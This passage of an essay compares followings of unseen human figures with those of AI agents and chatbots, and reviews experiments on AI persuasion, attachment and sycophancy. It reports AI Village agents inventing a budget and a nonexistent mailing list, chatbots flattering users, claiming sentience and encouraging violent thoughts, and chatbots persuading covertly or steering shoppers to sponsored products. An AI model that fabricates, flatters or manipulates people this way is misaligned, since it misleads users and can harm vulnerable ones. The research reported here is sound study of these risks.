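The agents in the AI Village have more freedom than Truth Terminal or Neuro-sama. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started the project in April 2025 with four agents. Each had its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and the agents worked toward one goal for weeks at a time. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that they can in principle do anything a person can do on a computer. For the first few months, viewers could join the chat and help.

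That May, the agents' goal became "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person." They had proposed the story themselves. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, staff hinted that a story alone was a little unambitious, and someone on Twitter suggested the hundred-person event.

The agents were bad at finding a venue. Over 26 days, they sent eight emails to possible hosts. One place wanted $7,500, but o3, an OpenAI model, had made up their budget. They hoped to use a free room at a library in Oakland, but it closed before the event was due to start. About a week before the event, staff told them to give up and pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

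The agents also struggled to find guests. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist, and the other agents recorded it in their memories as fact. They spent four days looking for it, even after several people had told them it was imaginary. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) also describes a series of sign-up forms that nobody could open because the agents had retyped the links incorrectly, and viewers taught them to copy and paste instead. Two days before the event, Claude Opus 4 checked the form and found that eight people had signed up.

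The agents still needed a human to run the event. Claude Sonnet 3.7 asked for one on Twitter, where it had gained several hundred followers, and Larissa Schiavo replied the day before the event. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls getting an email back within 15 minutes. She was working with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, but she says she volunteered mostly out of curiosity and because she was free that evening.

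Her account shows how an agent could win someone over without meaning to. When she took 17 minutes to answer an email, the agents' notes described her as their "PRIMARY HOPE." She writes that the phrase both filled her with dread and flattered her, because it made her feel like the one reasonable person who could save the day. She did not think the agents had feelings about it. She sent three emails in the next day and went to the park even though they had not replied.

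On June 18, between 20 and 25 people came (23, according to AI Digest's recap). Schiavo brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud and counted votes on what should happen next. A friend of the AI Village's developers filmed the event. When part of the story turned out to be missing, the agents fixed the slides while the audience waited. They also tried to order Schiavo a pizza but had no credit card. By coincidence, a nearby running group then offered the audience its leftover pizza, which unsettled some of the people there. Someone who heard only that the agents had wanted pizza and that pizza came could easily have credited the agents.

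The agents did get strangers to do something for them. One guest reported flying in from Texas. But Schiavo writes that she knew most of the guests, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. Some of them would probably have come anyway, since the event appealed to people interested in AI safety. Others may have come because of her, in which case the agents needed to persuade only one person who already had friends. Missionaries of the early Unification Church also did better through circles of friends than through public announcements.

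### Better agents, smaller crowds

The agents have tried to get people to do many other things, before and after the event in the park. The table lists some of these tasks, drawn from AI Digest's timeline and reports.

| Task | Date | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for two health charities | April–May 2025 | Gave $1,984 |
| Run a psychology experiment that needed 126 responses | September 2025 | Sent 39 responses |
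| Get charities to use a tool for finding benefits | October 2025 | Did not answer more than 50 emails |
| Clean up a park | February 2026 | 13 signed up |
| Raise money for Doctors Without Borders | Spring 2026 | Gave $510 |
| Hold a second event in San Francisco | June 2026 | 15 came, after more than 70 had said they would |

The experiment would have been useless even with all 126 responses, because the agents accidentally left out the difference between groups that it was supposed to test. Failures like this became less common as newer models joined. AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in early 2025, but the later audiences were smaller.

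*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall in donations mainly to a loss of human interest. In 2025, most of the money came from people who were watching the agents and could talk to them. By 2026, AI Digest had closed the chat to people, and an agent that raised money was no longer a novelty. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a post published under the name of one of the agents, mentions staff restrictions on unsolicited messages to humans as another obstacle. By then, the campaign had 12 donors, who had given about $27 each.

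After AI Digest removed the human helpers from the chat, the agents raised a quarter as much as in the first fundraiser, despite having better software. This is the closest any of the three projects came to testing how much the humans had contributed, but it is a poor test because the novelty had also worn off and the rules had changed. Still, the drop suggests that the first fundraiser owed much of its success to the company people had while watching, which resembles what Twitch viewers pay for.

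The second event was smoother than the first because a person did more of the work. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), staff assigned Schiavo to help from the start. She offered the agents two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one they chose, bought supplies and ran the evening with two friends. The agents wrote the schedule, tested the activities and corrected a wrong address before it appeared on the flyers. During the event, though, they missed cues, and when a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three of them gave different answers about what it was. Most of the people who said they would come did not attend, as saying yes took little commitment.

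Volunteers showed more initiative in the park cleanup than they had at either event. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* records that the agents formally requested human helpers and got no reply for days. Meanwhile, a woman named Alice came across the project, publicized it on Tumblr and offered to bring a group of four to a park in the Bronx. Before the planned date, she also cleaned a park in Philadelphia and sent the agents photographs.

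Nobody asked Alice to do the Philadelphia cleanup, and she got nothing for it. She wrote that people could know AI was "just a machine" and still see it as a friend. An afternoon of picking up litter is a modest sacrifice, but she made it for a cause the agents had promoted, and she recruited others. She also liked the idea of clean parks. A hundred supporters like her would be the beginnings of a movement, but the agents had only one.

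### When the followers are software too

In 2026 the agents promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI systems, including on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, so some of their effort never reached a person. Tekofsky reports that a single agent, Claude Opus, had written 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. The total alone could have made ClawPrint look like an active place to find donors.

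The religion Crustafarianism is a better-known example of the same problem. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch, opened in late January 2026. By the next day, it had a lobster-themed church with scriptures and a growing membership. The owner of the agent that founded the church wrote, "i woke up to 43 prophets" (ForkLog, 2026). If Moltbook's rules held, all 43 were AI agents, so the post is not evidence of any human followers. It is also weak evidence that AI agents invent religions when left alone. The owner had connected the agent to the site and says it did the rest overnight, but the post does not include the agent's instructions. The owners of the other 43 agents could also have told them to join.

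### People who take jobs from AI agents

An agent that cannot find volunteers may be able to pay someone. On February 1, 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs that require a body. People list their skills and hourly rates and get paid in cryptocurrency when they finish a job, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). By the first morning, 130 people had applied.

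RentAHuman had plenty of willing workers but less work for them. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) notes that the site claimed more than 70,000 workers when researchers could see only 83 profiles. Thirty people applied for a $40 job collecting a package from a post office, but the job remained undone. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing, as described in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

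The site has grown since then. Semafor counted more than 11,000 job ads, including one that paid $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. By July, 776,000 people had signed up, according to company figures in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Signing up takes a few minutes, and the lawyer who wrote that article did it out of curiosity, so the total is a poor measure of how many people have carried out an agent's orders.

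Credit is hard to assign here as well. The agent at the convention made a decision nobody had spelled out for it, but the organizers had presumably given it the job and the money. JURIST notes that an agent on the site usually acts for a company or a developer. A worker may not know who that is, and may not care as long as they get paid.

RentAHuman's founders are now trying larger jobs, including paid data collection for robotics firms and a laundromat with an AI manager, according to the company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator (2026). These jobs don't require workers to admire the manager, and the founders are running them partly to learn how agents hire and coordinate people and how they recover when something goes wrong.

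## What experiments show about AI persuasion and attachment

Some of the people who donated after hearing from the AI Village's agents might have given to charity anyway. Experimenters can account for this by randomly choosing who talks to a chatbot and comparing them with people who don't. Most experimenters have studied opinions, though, and adopting a new opinion is much less than becoming devoted.

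Persuasion, attachment and sacrifice can each happen without the others, so a large effect on people's opinions does not imply that they will become attached or take risks. A chatbot might convince a nurse that her country should give up its nuclear weapons, but she may feel nothing for the chatbot and forget its arguments within months. Another nurse may grow fond of a chatbot that she talks to every night, without changing her mind about anything. Neither has made a sacrifice, as she would if she blocked the road to a naval base at a chatbot's request, knowing that she could lose her job.

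### Shifts in political opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers collected almost 77,000 responses from British adults, who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group.

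Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners worked less well than the simple instruction. One was appealing to the other person's moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws people out about their own experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

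Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by about three points. The more persuasive one was from March 2025, the same month as the version that #keep4o campaigners want back. People may have found it convincing for some of the same reasons they found it lovable, but the experiment did not measure attachment. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

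GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from roughly 80 percent to 60 percent when researchers told it to rely on facts, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

A team led by Hause Lin tested chatbots during three election campaigns and published the results in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports on the test with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The shift toward Harris was about four times as large as the effect of traditional campaign ads. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by about 10 points.

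Fewer people changed how they meant to vote, about one in 10 in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not about their own.

The largest shift came in a test with 500 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Most of them had probably thought much less about psychedelics than other Americans had about Trump. An AI may therefore win agreement more easily on an unfamiliar cause than on one where people have already taken sides.

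### A contest with professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against skilled human persuaders, who could win up to £1,000 for performing well. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. Participants were not told whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

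| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

For the coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending them. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, so its advantage seems to have come more from how much it said than from eloquence or warmth. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they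 thought their partner had lied.

Most of the AI's persuasive effect wore off. In the earlier British experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American election study. Five to ten months after the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Conversations, like Collins's rituals, may need repeating, but nobody has yet tested whether talking to a persuasive chatbot every week would make the change last.

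### Signatures and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether British adults signed a real petition after talking about it with an AI model. Each person discussed one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. In the first experiment, people who had discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

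The models that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing minds but the worst for getting people to sign. The best strategy for signatures combined several techniques, such as helping people plan how they would act and asking for small commitments before larger ones. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

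Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it. The Dutch campaign against cruise missiles had struggled to get its sympathizers to act, and an AI may be quite good at getting such people to do so, at least when the action is small.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for the charity Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence. Of these experiments, only this one checked whether people kept giving. When the researchers offered participants another £1 four and a half months later, neither the fundraisers nor Claude had a detectable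 effect on how much they gave.

People also bought what an AI recommended. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of 2,012 people, chatbots steered shoppers toward sponsored books. Only 22 percent of the shoppers a chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. When the researchers later explained the manipulation and offered cash in place of the book, the vast majority kept the book.

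Everyone in these studies was paid to take part and had agreed to a conversation, whereas the AI Village's agents had to find people who would listen. The participants' sacrifices were also tiny. None were asked to risk losing a job or being arrested, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow that.

### What changes when people know it is an AI

Labeling messages as AI-written has made little difference to how persuasive they are, which bears on whether a leader revealed to be software would lose its influence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. Support rose by 9.7 points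 on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a GPT-5.6 model that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The model moved opinion by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent notice that it was an AI. The notice gave them little new information, since at least 98 percent of people in every group realized they were talking to a chatbot.

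A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for, how to persuade, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. In this group, the chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points. They silently argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign. They learned of the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. If the concealment bothered them most, an AI that openly asked for converts, as missionaries do, might lose less of its persuasive effect.

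Labeling a message as AI-written seems to matter more when the message offers sympathy than when it offers facts, perhaps because part of the comfort in sympathy comes from believing that somebody feels it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose between a caring message from a human and one from an AI. They preferred to hear from humans, but when they picked the AI, they rated its messages as better and felt more heard. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which people found the same words less empathetic when they thought an AI had written them.

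Observers are less sensitive to the source. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that people judging replies to someone else's troubles rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when they knew who had written each. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), readers also preferred AI-written relationship advice, however it was labelled. However, 31 percent failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label. Observers may also find it easier to judge the words alone because they don't need comfort themselves.

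The best evidence on closeness comes from Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. For 15 minutes, 492 students at German universities swapped answers to questions with a partner. The partner's answers had been prepared earlier, either by a real person or by PaLM 2, a now very outdated Google model, writing as an invented student. When everyone believed their partner was human, those who discussed personal subjects felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones, apparently because the AI's answers contained more personal information. When participants believed their partner was an AI, they wrote shorter answers and felt less close, though still somewhat close.

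An AI can tell people that it is an AI and still persuade them about as well, but they may like it somewhat less. That may hurt a leader more than a campaigner, because a campaigner only needs people to agree.

### Attachment over weeks and months

Fifteen minutes is too short to form the kind of bond that #keep4o campaigners described. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

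Whatever the format, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to end the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how long to use it, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, and lonely people may have talked to it more.

Surveys suggest that many people use chatbots for company, though the share varies with the question asked. Moore and colleagues cite surveys finding that 16 percent of American adults had used AI for social companionship and 8 percent of British adults used it weekly for emotional purposes. Among American teenagers, 52 percent in one survey regularly used AI for companionship, and 13 percent in another used it for emotional support.

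A Gallup study that 404 Media reported in November 2026 covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. But 93 percent of the whole sample had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with AI companions must have had a human friend too. Lofland and Stark thought such outside ties hindered conversion.

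*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions to find out what attracts people to chatbots. Users liked that a chatbot was always available, did not judge them and did not expect anything in return. People who value not having to give anything back may be annoyed when a chatbot starts asking for things. None of these studies tested what people would do for a chatbot they had grown fond of.

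### Delusions in long conversations

The strongest changes of belief on record come from conversations that lasted weeks or months. Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs, many through a support group, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 categories of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They used a Gemini model to sort all 391,562 messages and checked 560 by hand. Its labels matched the researchers' about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

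More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. About 16 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Affection could keep people talking, or people who talk for hours could become affectionate. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

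Some of these users acted on their beliefs, or wanted to. One tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, wanted to kill the company's employees and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Such people can come much closer to making a serious sacrifice for an AI than anyone in the persuasion experiments. But the researchers looked for people who had suffered harm, so their percentages describe very bad cases and can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. The same limit applies to the 43 cases that RAND, an American research organization, has collected.

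### How flattery can mislead a rational person

It is tempting to assume that only gullible or ill people could be misled like this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to test that assumption. The user in it is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous, and in truth they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

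1. She voices an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her confidence. If she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60 percent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two news items about vaccines.
3. It tells her about one of them.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot picked the item fairly.

She starts at even odds that vaccines are dangerous. An item is alarming with probability 2/5 if vaccines are safe and 3/5 if they are dangerous. An alarming item therefore multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and a reassuring item divides them by 1.5.

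| Alarming items heard, minus reassuring ones | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her confidence that they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

A fair chatbot picks a news item at random. Only 40 percent of the items are alarming, so the user drifts toward the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, inventing news if necessary. If she happens to voice a worry first, the chatbot confirms it, which makes her more likely to voice it again. In simulations of 100 rounds, half the users of a chatbot that was always sycophantic became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

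Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth only partly helps, because it can still choose which truth to tell. When she voices her fear, it can mention a true alarming item unless both of the day's items are reassuring, which happens 36 percent of the time (3/5 × 3/5). It can therefore feed her fear the other 64 percent of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, it mentions an alarming item only if both are alarming, which happens 16 percent of the time. With these numbers, once she is more than about 71 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, most of what she hears will be both true and alarming. Three alarming items at the start are enough to take her past that point.

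Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and tries to work out how much. She is misled less often but is still at risk. They mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He kept spiraling even though he suspected his chatbot of sycophancy. On its advice, he had taken more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

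The simulated user gets all her news from the chatbot, while most real people can ask a doctor or a friend, so the model fits a typical user less well than it fits someone as isolated as Torres became. It also shows why sycophancy alone is a poor way to build a movement. The chatbot has no aim of its own, so it makes each user surer of whatever she said early on. Half of the simulated users ended up sure that vaccines were dangerous, and most of the rest became just as sure that they were safe. To build a following, a chatbot would have to push all its users in the same direction, including those who started out disagreeing with it.

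## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares ten figures or groups of figures whose followers could not meet them. For Mullah Omar, who had once appeared in public, it covers only the years after he disappeared. "Highest cost" means the largest sacrifice on record, which only a few followers may have made.

| Figure | Kind of absence | Who carried the message | What followers could do | Did followers meet? | Highest cost accepted | Could the figure direct action? | Duration |
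|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satoshi Nakamoto | Pseudonymous, silent since 2011 | Satoshi, then developers and holders | Write code, run software, hold coins | Online at first, in person from 2011 | Long unpaid work | By persuasion until 2011 | Since 2008 |
| Q | Anonymous, perhaps several people | Archivists and promoters | Decode posts, recruit, run for office | Mostly online, some at rallies | Prison or death | Set puzzles, ordered no attack | Since 2017 |
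| Mullah Omar | In hiding, then dead | Deputies and a council | Fight | Yes, in armed units | Death | Less and less | 2001–2015 |
| Islamic State caliphs | Hidden under assumed names | Spokesmen and official media | Pledge allegiance, fight | Yes, in armed units | Death | Unclear, as deputies ran operations | Since 2019 |
| Islamic State online guides | Abroad, in touch by message | The guides themselves | Plot attacks | Some did | Prison or death | Yes, a few recruits at a time | Mostly 2014–2020 |
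| GPT-4o | No body, private replies | Users and volunteers | Petition, post, cancel | Mostly online, one small vigil | Over a year of unpaid time | Little sign that it did | Since 2025 |
| Spiral Personas | No body, private replies | Their users | Post, share prompts, found forums | Online | Unpaid time and ridicule | Each could urge on its own user | Since early 2025 |
| Truth Terminal | No body, posts picked by a human | Its account, an investor, traders | Reply, buy a coin | Online | Money, mostly speculative | Endorsed a coin | Since 2024 |
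| Neuro-sama | No body, animated character | Its developer's channel | Watch, chat, pay | In a live chat | Money | Only through the channel | Since 2022 |
| AI Village agents | No body, own accounts | The agents and human helpers | Donate, attend, clean parks | Yes, at small events | Travel or a day's unpaid work | Small tasks, with help | Since 2025 |

### How the predictions fared

If Collins is right, followers who never gather will rarely take serious risks. The cases mostly support this. Fighters for the Taliban and the Islamic State accepted the gravest dangers in the largest numbers, and they lived alongside one another. People who met mainly online usually gave time or money. But some people recruited by the Islamic State's online guides risked prison or death after little or no contact with comrades, so gathering in person isn't necessary. It may also explain less of the fighters'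 courage than it seems to, since the armed groups also had money, weapons and territory.

Weber's account implies that an unseen figure needs either fresh proof of something extraordinary or intermediaries who take over the figure's authority. All the human figures with lasting followings had intermediaries, but this only weakly supports the account, because any large following will probably include people who interpret its founder. The #keep4o campaign comes closest to an exception. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from regular use in ChatGPT in February 2026, and nobody issues statements in its name, but some campaigners are still trying to bring it back. They are few, though, and ten months is short compared with the 13 years that Omar's name outlasted his public appearances.

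The studies of conversion and of Freedom Summer suggest that followers with close ties to one another give more than those whose only strong tie is to the figure. Testing this would require comparing people within each following, which the evidence on these groups rarely allows. Individual stories are mixed. The QAnon followers who stayed together in Dallas for months gave up more than most believers did, but Matthew Wright acted alone when he blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam.

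The same research suggested that AI users with private personas would seldom act together until they found one another. #keep4o fits this, since 11 percent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions. Spiralists also found one another but did much less together, having no common demand that required it.

Omar's fighters risked more than the followers of Satoshi or Q. They belonged to an armed organization whose members already knew one another, which explains their sacrifices better than Omar's earlier appearances do. Collins's work suggested instead that leaders who won their first followers in person would get greater sacrifices after disappearing than figures who were unseen from the start. But the public has never seen any of the Islamic State's recent caliphs in that role, and their fighters, who belong to the same kind of organization,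 face the same dangers as Omar's did.

### Recognition without command

Followers' recognition was enough to give a figure prestige, but not to make people obey. Bitcoin's users honored Satoshi but still rejected a change Satoshi had once sketched. The Egyptian activist Wael Ghonim had a similar experience. He founded a Facebook page that became an organizing hub for the 2011 uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. According to the sociologist Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the regime held him in custody for a while without knowing who he was.

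After his release, protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square welcomed him joyfully, and the government invited him to the presidential palace. But he had no special power over the crowd. Tufekci argues that he could not have sold the protesters out even if he had wanted to. Other activists later attacked him so often online that he left social media for two years.

Contact among followers often replaced contact with the leader. Taliban commanders could fight without hearing from Omar because they dealt with their own men and deputies instead. Bitcoin's early developers talked to one another by email, and some of Q's readers did so on message boards. The online guides relied less on contact among recruits because they gave each one a lot of private attention.

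Absence protected some figures better than others. Nobody has prosecuted Satoshi or Q under those names, but the first three caliphs after Baghdadi were all dead within four years. Chatbots had little of this protection, since OpenAI knew where GPT-4o was running and could turn it off. Hiding also weakened leaders' control, because followers could not easily consult them. Two years after Omar died, his deputy endorsed peace talks in his name, and the QAnon promoter Michael Protzman drew a crowd with a claim that Q had denied.

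### Public figures and private personas

Satoshi, Q and the leaders of the armed groups each sent the same messages to many people. When Q posted a drop, thousands of readers saw the same text and knew that others were reading it. They could argue about it, divide up the research and recognize fellow believers by their slogans. Very few could expect an answer from Q.

A ChatGPT user gets an answer in seconds, and it may refer to something the user said last month. That can deepen commitment, because the persona can respond to each user's doubts and offer comfort when it is needed. But a persona that adapts to its user also tends to follow that user's existing inclinations, so many users may be strongly attached and still want different things.

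Coordination is harder still for a chatbot. Suppose that Q and a chatbot each ask a thousand people to come to a city square on Saturday. Q's readers can see one another's replies and judge whether there will be a crowd. Each chatbot user gets a private message and doesn't know whether anyone else got one. Many people will stay home unless they expect others to come, as the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles showed. A company could solve this by sending every user the same request and reporting how many had accepted, but there is no sign that anyone did so in these cases. OpenAI unintentionally did part of this for #keep4o by giving its users the same bad news on the same day.

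How the followings differ depends more on the form of contact than on whether the figure is human. Neuro-sama, a software performer, has one audience, whose members can coordinate thousands of payments around a single counter. The Islamic State's human guides worked privately and produced scattered plots rather than a mass movement.

### Movements that assemble faster than they can decide

Finding one another online does not teach people how to make decisions together. Tufekci, who took part in and studied protests in several countries, compares the internet to Sherpas who carry equipment and oxygen for inexperienced climbers on Mount Everest. The climbers get high up without the skills they will need if something goes wrong.

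Organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent six months on the logistics alone, using index cards and paper files. That tedious work taught them to trust one another, delegate tasks and settle disagreements. Zeynep Tufekci calls such gains "network internalities." Organizers can now use a hashtag to gather a crowd without first developing these abilities. In *A Response to Johanne Kübler’s A Review of Zeynep Tufekci* (2019), she writes that a big protest used to come at the end of a long organizing effort and now comes at the beginning.

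The weakness shows when circumstances change. In 2013, protesters occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul to stop the government from building on it. The government offered to put the park's future to a national vote, and the protesters split over whether to accept. They talked in groups of hundreds for about nine hours, but nobody had the authority to make a decision for the group. Some began taking down their tents while others stayed, and the police then cleared the park.

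Tufekci calls this inability to change course a "tactical freeze." She also sees advantages in having no leader, because the authorities then have no one to buy off or kill. She notes exceptions, such as the activists in Greece and Spain who broke away from protest movements to start political parties. Most of her examples are left-leaning movements that distrust authority, so her account may apply less well to a group devoted to a leader.

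In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters without central leaders changed tactics repeatedly, from marches to airport sit-ins to human chains. *Affordances, movement dynamics, and a centralized digital communication platform* (Lee, Liang and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of this to LIHKG, a forum that showed everyone the same lists of popular posts, ranked by users' reactions. Users could not follow particular people, so it was hard for anyone to become a lasting opinion leader. In a newspaper poll at one march, 55 percent of respondents named LIHKG the movement's most influential medium. But Lee and colleagues think LIHKG worked partly because moderates and radicals had already agreed not to turn on one another.

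Nepal is a more striking counterexample. A participant in the September 2025 protests said "we didn’t know who was leading it" (*Voting on Discord Was a Very Gen Z Way of Doing Politics*, Global Issues, 2026). After the prime minister resigned, thousands of people used the chat service Discord to choose Sushila Karki, who became interim prime minister. In March 2026, a party founded four years earlier won a parliamentary majority.

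Rajbhandari, who interviewed 23 activists and five politicians, argues that the movement succeeded partly because groups emerged to represent it and negotiate, and partly because the army accepted a legitimate transition. This supports much of Tufekci's argument, since the protesters did better once they had people who could speak for them. The protesters also could not control everyone who joined in. According to Chenoweth and Cebul's *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (2026), dozens died as a crowd burned down the parliament building and politicians' homes. Serbian students avoided a freeze by holding open assemblies, and they kept up their protests for more than a year, according to CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups.

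An unseen leader could settle an argument that a leaderless crowd could not, but only if followers knew the leader's message was genuine and agreed to be bound by it. An unverifiable email sent in Satoshi's name in 2015 did not settle the dispute among Bitcoin's users over block size, which they ended by splitting. Splitting works for a currency, but protesters who disagree about whether to keep occupying a park cannot carry out both choices.

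### The attempts that nobody remembers

The table includes only figures who became well known enough for journalists or researchers to write about. It leaves out Q's forgotten predecessors on 4chan, for example, so we can't use it to estimate how likely an unseen figure is to succeed. That would require a count of everyone who tried, including those who gave up after a week. No such count exists for would-be leaders, but researchers have made similar ones for online groups and petitions.

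Most online groups never attract many active members. *Are All Successful Communities Alike?* (2019) reports that only 5 percent of the Reddit communities created in 2014 attracted ten users within three months. In *Governing online goods* (2022), which covers 67,462 Reddit communities, the typical community had no user who posted at least five comments in a month. *Commit* (2024) cites research showing that about a third of new groups on the Chinese messaging app WeChat become inactive within days, though many of these were probably meant only for a single dinner or trip.

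Signing a petition takes less effort than joining a movement, and most petitions fail too. *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2013) tracked 19,789 petitions to the British government. Half got one signature, 5 percent reached 500, and 0.1 percent reached the 100,000 needed for a parliamentary debate. On the White House's petition site, 1.6 percent reached the threshold for a response, according to *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017).

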